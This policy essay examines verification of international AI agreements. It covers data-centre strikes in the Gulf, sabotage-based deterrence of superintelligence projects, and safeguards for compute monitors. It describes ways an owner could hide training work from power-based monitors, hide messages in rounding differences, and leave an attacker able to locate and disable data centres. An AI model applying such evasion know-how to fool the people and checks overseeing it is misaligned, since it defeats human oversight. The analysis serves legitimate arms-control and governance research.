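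RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the Emirati sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its media later listed American technology companies as targets. The Georgia Tech article says they may have been targets of opportunity. Data centres are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own. Iran also fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, hitting airports and hotels as well. The case for intent is weakest in Bahrain, where the drone struck near the building, although that is the site Fars said Iran had chosen.

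Later attacks make an accident less plausible. Iranian media claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, had also hit a state bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March.

How Iran located the Amazon buildings is not public, but it did not need a declaration to find them. A large data centre stays in one place for years, and satellite images can show its outdoor cooling machinery and generators. Builders, suppliers and staff also know the address. An attack on a data centre needs less precision than the one on Fordow did, because destroying the cooling equipment can shut the site down without hitting the chips.

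### Deterrence by sabotage

A year before the Gulf strikes, three Americans proposed using this vulnerability to keep the peace. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's AI chief. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), argues that no major power could safely let a rival build superintelligent AI first, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it.

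"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states are likely to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. If every government expects this, the threat should deter them all from starting one. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

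The sabotage could begin with spying, then move on to secretly spoiling a training run, then to cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and later to a physical attack on the building. The paper advises governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also suggests inspections by AI systems that could check a project without exposing its secrets.

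A government making this threat has to know which projects are dangerous, how close they are to success and which buildings they depend on. After an attack, it has to find out whether the project has stopped. These needs match the "find", "fix", "track" and "assess" steps of the targeting cycle. Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, this threat requires no agreement, and monitoring would support an attack from the start, without having to be converted to that use.

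The proposal has some advantages. It does not depend on trust, and the Gulf strikes show that even a country far behind in AI can put data centres out of action for months. It also gives a government that falls behind an alternative to racing or giving in.

But a bid for AI dominance is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. A company may use the same chips for a dangerous project and an ordinary product, and AI systems doing research may look from outside like those answering customers. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

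A government that expects sabotage will hide its projects, spread them out and protect them, which makes them harder to monitor. Its rival may then want to strike early, a pressure Lieber and Press also describe for small nuclear arsenals.

Secret sabotage is a weak deterrent, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault. An open attack is a clear warning but could start a war. Israel and the United States bombed a country without nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, would be far riskier, so a threat to carry one out might not be believable.

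Iran's case also casts doubt on what an attack achieves. The bombing in June 2025 wrecked the known enrichment plants, but the attackers went to war again eight months later, citing the nuclear programme among their reasons. By then they could no longer rely on inspectors to tell them where the uranium was. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project might likewise set it back but know less about the next one.

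Supporters can reply that even an uncertain threat of sabotage might persuade a government to slow down or accept inspections. That is plausible, but the inspected country would then be giving information to a rival that had already announced it might use it for sabotage.

### What a list of data centres would add

Satellites can already find the largest sites, such as Horinger, so a declared list would mainly expose small ones and let an attacker confirm that it had found every site. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal.

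In an invented example, a country has 500,000 AI chips. Nine large sites hold 50,000 each, and the other 50,000 are in 100 clusters of 500, too small to find reliably from space. An attacker that relied only on satellites to find targets could destroy the nine sites and leave a tenth of the chips. Those 50,000 chips would need about 180 days for the training run that took 100,000 chips 90 days in the earlier example, and probably much longer, because scattered clusters exchange data slowly. With a complete list of sites, the attacker could also target the remaining chips, but it would have to hit another 100 places.

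So the list adds little for an attacker that wants to interrupt one very large training run, which is what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind, but much more for one that wants to stop a country's AI work for years.

Iran evidently knew, or could have found out, where Amazon's buildings were, but it probably did not know what ran inside them. A list giving each site's owner and the number and type of its chips would show which sites could support a large training run, though not whose work they were doing on a particular day. Information about what a site does could protect some buildings as well as expose others. RUSI points out that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether a commercial data centre does military work, which they need to know to judge whether an attack is lawful. A declaration that a site was purely civilian might keep it off a target list if the enemy believed it and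 wanted to avoid hitting civilian sites.

A list gives even less information about timing, because under MIRI's draft the 90-day example run could start and finish between two updates. Power meters and network devices would reveal much more.

The owner can resume training from a saved snapshot, so knowing the timing would help an attacker less than it might seem. Suppose an attacker destroys the example site on day 80 of 90. If the owner copies a snapshot to another site every day, it loses at most a day's work and could finish the run in about three weeks on half as many chips. If the only snapshots were in the building, it loses all 80 days of work, as some of Amazon's customers lost data they had kept in a single zone. An attacker would also want to know where the copies are. A register of AI chips would not show this, because the copies can be kept on an ordinary storage server.

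## Safeguards for AI monitoring, tested against the earlier cases

No treaty has yet put monitoring equipment in AI data centres, so governments can still decide what the equipment will be able to do, what it will report and who may open it. Each of the four routes from monitoring to attack needs a different safeguard. Most safeguards cost money or make cheating harder to detect. The earlier cases give some idea of which would work.

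### Equipment that can measure but not act

A monitor cannot shut down a data centre with a device that can only observe it. A clamp-on power meter, for example, senses the magnetic field around a cable without being part of the circuit, so it cannot cut the supply. Many household smart meters, by contrast, contain a switch that the electricity company can operate remotely. A passive optical splitter sends a share of the light in a network cable to a recorder and lets the rest continue. Kimpson and colleagues point out that engineers could fit existing data centres with sensors outside the chips, and that the readings would reach the verifier without passing through anything the operator controls.

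Other designs are riskier. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes sending all of a cluster's traffic through a verifier's "interlock", which keeps fingerprints of the encrypted data. Because all traffic must pass through the interlock, whoever controlled it could cut off the data centre. A splitter would be safer for the owner, but it could only report a forbidden transfer, not block it.

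Software needs a limit too, because an update could add a function that the host never accepted. The device should probably accept an update only if both governments have examined and signed it. Banning updates would be simpler, but then nobody could repair a security flaw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that some hardware has its cryptography built in, so if a method becomes obsolete, somebody has to replace the device. Requiring both signatures would let either government veto a repair, so the agreement would have to say what happens while a repair is blocked, such as extra visits by inspectors.

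The Predator's history suggests that a physical limit delays conversion but doesn't prevent it, since engineers adapted the aircraft and the missile within months. A device in a foreign data centre is better protected because the host can watch for attempts to modify it. The INF Treaty had a rule worth copying, under which one armed missile could make every missile of its type count as a weapon. If the host found a hidden control function in one monitoring device, a similar rule would let it remove every device of that model. But the American government decided for itself that the treaty allowed an armed Predator, so a joint body would have to apply the new rule.

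### One answer instead of 2,160 readings

Data reuse is harder to prevent because some data has to leave the building. An information barrier limits the risk by measuring something secret and releasing only an agreed result.

Inspectors used narrow measurements of this kind under the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed only containers big enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. These limits seem to have worked well, partly because inspectors used each measurement to answer one agreed question about an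 object both sides could see.

Suppose an AI agreement requires countries to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a meter at the earlier example's 100,000-chip data centre records the site's work every hour. It would take 90 × 24 = 2,160 readings over 90 days. Someone with the log could learn when runs start and stop, how often equipment fails and when the site is busiest, which could help them time an attack. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) warns that such records reveal how and when systems are used and where the work runs.

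The treaty only requires checking whether the total passed 10²⁶. That yes-or-no answer is one bit, while the log can hold up to about 14,000 bits if each reading is a whole percentage of the site's capacity. A sealed counter could add up the readings, release the answer and erase the rest.

The drawback is that the alarm comes late. At 40 per cent of full speed, the site performs 1.44 × 10²³ operations an hour and passes the limit after about 694 hours, on day 29. A counter that reports only on day 90 raises the alarm 61 days later, when the model is finished. Daley argues that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information, not a warning. A counter that reported weekly would show "no" four times and then "yes" on day 35, about six days after the site passed the limit. It would also reveal the week in which the site passed the limit, but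 still far less than the hourly log.

The agreement should fix the limit and the dates in advance so that the verifier cannot change them. If the verifier could choose a new limit each time, seven answers about the same period would reveal the site's total to within 1 per cent of capacity, because each answer halves the remaining range.

An honest count of operations also requires chips that the verifier can trust. A power meter avoids this problem but measures energy, not computation. In the test that Kimpson and colleagues analyse, the verifier raises an alarm if

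E > rC + E₀

where E is the total energy used, C is the declared number of operations, r is the most energy that one declared operation could plausibly take, and E₀ is the most that everything else, such as cooling and idle chips, could plausibly use. The test needs only the total for the whole period. A sealed meter could apply it without releasing any hourly readings, and this test would detect just as much.

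But the test is weak because an owner can run the declared work more efficiently than usual and spend the spare energy on hidden work. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of declared capacity. Their worst-case limit on hidden work was above 100 per cent of declared capacity, partly because hidden work can use a simpler number format, which the A100 processes twice as fast.

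Readings from inside the chips can show more about the kind of work being done. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that uses power, temperature, memory and utilisation readings to detect whether a chip is training a model, without access to the model or its data. Kimpson and colleagues object that the owner controls the hardware producing these readings, and that such software becomes less accurate when the owner disguises the work.

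*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as the number of training operations would not be enough to catch covert development. That seems right for a rule about what a model can do, but a total is the right measurement for a rule about the size of a run, if the verifier can trust it.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm during nuclear disarmament that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. It is the best-known scheme for answering one question about a secret object.

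The inspectors first need a warhead they have good reason to trust, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. They compare other warheads with it. A machine sends neutrons through each warhead into a grid of detectors. The neutron counts would form a picture of the warhead's interior, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with the reverse of that picture. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total.

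Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector. The host loads that detector with 700. If a fake lets 400 through, the detector shows 1,100. Random variation is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the extra 100 stands out. The host also varies the starting counts at random, so that a genuine warhead produces the same amount of variation in every detector. The inspectors see a uniform grid and learn nothing about the design. *ZKPs* (2020) describes the same idea with photographic film, which comes out flat grey if the objects match.

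A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspectors have the host prepare two sets of detectors, then choose at random which to use with the trusted warhead and which with the one they are testing. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, the inspectors have an even chance of pairing it with the trusted warhead and exposing the fraud. Over ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to about one in a thousand.

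*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the method on ordinary metal objects. Its detectors had no electronics, so no one could hide software in them to save the picture. No treaty has used the scheme, so it is untested against a government determined to cheat. It also cannot detect warheads that the host keeps elsewhere.

### Proving that a training run followed the rules

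*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a counterpart for AI. Before training, the owner commits to a secret description of the run. During the run, the computers fingerprint their intermediate results and combine the fingerprints into one short code. Observations of the network tie this record to what the machines did. The owner then proves mathematically, without revealing the description, that the calculations followed it and the treaty's rules.

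Peigné and colleagues estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10 per cent. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. The 36-month estimate may be optimistic, because the researchers list 13 unsolved problems. Their design also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for each piece of text. It doesn't cover models such as DeepSeek's V3, which use only some of their parameters at a time.

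Until such proofs work, someone would have to repeat part of the computing to verify it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests that the owner could do this inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do it inside one that the owner controls. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences, a cheat can hide messages in those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern software for running finished models reproduces its output exactly if the verifier knows certain details of the original run, so the check can be a simple pass or fail.

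Some claims about a secret cannot be proved reliably while keeping it hidden. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend on how a "black box" answers questions about a secret. Both sides can question the box, but neither can describe how it works. A verifier that never asks the box about the secret won't notice if the owner invented one, and a verifier that does ask must already know the secret. The paper proves that the chances of rejecting an honest claim, accepting a false one and exposing the secret must add up to more than 0.36, so no scheme can make all three tiny.

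This does not rule out proofs about training runs, because the owner can write out the calculation in full. It may be a bigger problem for rules that depend on a human expert's judgement, such as whether a piece of research is dangerous.

The same paper uses a method that could protect old records. It mixes random numbers into each fingerprint, so that even someone with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing about the data from the fingerprint. If someone later broke the underlying cryptography, an owner might be able to forge records, but a rival still could not read them.

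### What a leakage test can show

A mathematical proof describes an ideal system, and a real one may leak in ways the proof does not cover. Researchers can test for such leaks, as in the six-task study that Daley cites, but *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a test can disprove a promise of privacy, by finding an attack that works better than the promise allows, but cannot confirm it, because someone may find a better attack.

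The paper adds that attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the program kept the right things secret. Even when the data and the model are sealed, the timing of jobs can reveal a laboratory's research strategy.

Six separate tasks could therefore each have a low leakage score even if an intelligence agency could learn a lot by combining their results with satellite images and purchasing records. Daley wants tests that allow repeated questions and outside data. He also wants limits on how long the monitor keeps information, and records that let the inspected country check how the monitor handled it.

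### Equipment that both sides can open

Misuse of access calls for different safeguards, because a hidden sensor bypasses the agreed measurement. In Iraq, the host did not know what the camera relays were supposed to contain. If both sides design the equipment, both have the drawings, so the host can check it for hidden parts.

Britain and Norway tried this with an information barrier, which they began building in 2007. It examined a radioactive object and showed a green or red light. The two countries are allies and Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the project tested the engineering more than it tested trust between rivals. Rivals would also worry about what they revealed to each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work could expose sensitive technology, and that inspectors in data centres could learn about the hardware's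 vulnerabilities. Simple devices made from older parts would reveal less.

The host also has to know that each device matches the drawings. The supplier could deliver more devices than needed, and the host could choose at random which to take apart and where to install the rest. If 20 of 1,000 devices contain a hidden transmitter and the host dismantles 100, it has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one device contains a transmitter, the chance is 10 per cent. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread tampering than a single bad device. Random placement would still prevent the supplier from choosing which building that device ended up in.

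Taking a device apart helps only if the host can understand what it finds. Baker and colleagues say that matching a scanned chip to its published design still needs research. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that is meant to work without any chip that both sides trust. The system would repeat the same calculations on separate hardware and compare the results, with physical monitoring as a further protection.

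A data centre's owner also has an advantage that Iraq did not. The camera relays in Iraq had to transmit by radio, which made hidden equipment somewhat harder to detect. An owner can put a network monitor in a shielded room and let its results out through one slow cable.

Employing inspectors directly, as UNMOVIC did, avoids having governments pay their salaries and expect them back afterwards, but it cannot stop an individual from spying. Iran accuses the IAEA, which hires its own staff, of leaking. A new AI inspectorate would also struggle to recruit, since many of the best specialists work for the companies it would inspect. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres away from military sites and building them apart from ordinary data centres, so that inspectors see less.

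### No blanket exception for monitors

The ABM Treaty exempted radars built for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet Union cited this exemption to justify its radar at Krasnoyarsk. An AI treaty could create the same problem by exempting "computing for verification".

In the earlier example, re-running 3 per cent of a large training run took about 3,000 chips for 90 days. Those chips can perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, nine times the limit that MIRI's draft treaty would put on a whole training run. A government that gained control of the verification site could train a banned model there. The treaty should therefore list the site's chips by serial number, count their work towards the same limits and let both sides check the programs running on them.

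An exception for safety testing would be just as hard to police, since testers could use it to search for flaws to exploit. A narrower rule could list the programs that testers may attack and require testers to report any new flaw to the program's maker.

Inspectors' equipment also needs some protection, since a host that could open it at any time might tamper with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a sensible compromise that lets the host examine the equipment when inspectors arrive but forbids it from interfering with approved items afterward.

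Narrow definitions should improve detection, because they leave fewer ways to hide a violation. But they go out of date, and both sides would have to agree on every change.

### A promise not to attack listed sites

These safeguards cannot hide the locations of declared data centres from the monitor. A treaty can still forbid governments from attacking these centres, as an agreement between India and Pakistan does for their nuclear sites.

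The two governments signed their agreement on 31 December 1988, and it entered into force in 1991. It covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores of radioactive material, and it forbids each country to damage the other's sites "directly or indirectly". Every 1 January since 1992, they have exchanged lists giving the latitude and longitude of each site, and the 35th exchange was in January 2026. The lists are secret, and no inspectors check them. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

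In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where some analysts think Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had hit the hills as well. An Indian air marshal denied this, and the IAEA said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. Neither country is confirmed to have attacked a nuclear installation during the fighting.

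The agreement may not deserve much of the credit. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and radiation from a damaged reactor could cross the border, so they had good reasons for restraint without it. But they have exchanged lists through a war in 1999 and several later crises, and there is no sign that the lists led to an attack.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws a similar lesson from other agreements, concluding that governments found the risks manageable. Nearly all states declare their nuclear energy sites to the IAEA, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. The later attacks on Iran's declared sites make this conclusion look too optimistic for weaker countries. Iran had no mutual promise of this kind with Israel or the United States, and it could not threaten nuclear retaliation.

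A similar promise between the United States and China would be more credible, since both have nuclear weapons and both have data centres to lose. It would also give each government a reason to declare its smaller sites, because the promise would protect only the sites on the list. Still, governments may be less reluctant to bomb a data centre than a nuclear site, because bombing a data centre spreads no radiation. The wording would have to cover cyberattacks and attacks on power supplies, and specify whether a site would lose its protection if it did military work.

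The promise would also conflict with some proposals for limiting AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on the threat of sabotage, and MIRI's draft treaty allows attacks on hardware as a last resort. A government cannot promise never to attack a listed data centre and also threaten to attack it over a violation. An exception for proven violations would bring back the question of who decides whether a violation has been proven.

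### Who would pay

| Safeguard | Cost in detection | Who would bear the other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure-only devices | Little, but they cannot stop a violation | Governments, which would buy the devices and replace outdated ones |
| Totals and delayed answers | Later warnings; disguised work is easier to miss | The verifying government, which would have less time to respond |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Little if they work, but they cannot reveal undeclared chips | Chip owners, who would lose some computing power |
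| Joint design and random dismantling | Little, but monitoring would start later | Both governments, which would pay for the design and the dismantled devices |
| Staff employed by the verifying body | Fewer specialists | Member states, or the inspected country, as when Iraq's oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC |
| Narrow definitions | None | The verifying body, which would have to account for its own computing |
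| A promise not to attack | None directly | Governments that would give up the threat of force |

Proofs could cost chip owners a lot of money, though only a small share of what the cluster costs. If proofs slowed the example run by 5 per cent, the owner would lose the work of 5,000 chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, those chips cost about $155 million, out of $3.1 billion for the whole cluster.

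The research needs money before there is any treaty, and companies have little reason to pay for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) could fund it.

### What no safeguard can bind

All these technical safeguards apply only to information that passes through the agreement. Daley points out that they cannot limit what a country's intelligence agencies infer from other sources. A rival's satellites would still photograph the data centres, and infrared sensors might show when a site was under heavy load, revealing part of the information sealed in the counter.

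An agreement also cannot undo what a monitor has already learned. A country that withdraws can unplug the monitoring devices the same day. If the information barriers worked, its code and models remain secret, but its rival still knows where the data centres are. The country can move small clusters, but it would have to rebuild a site that draws 70 megawatts somewhere else, and satellites could probably find it again.
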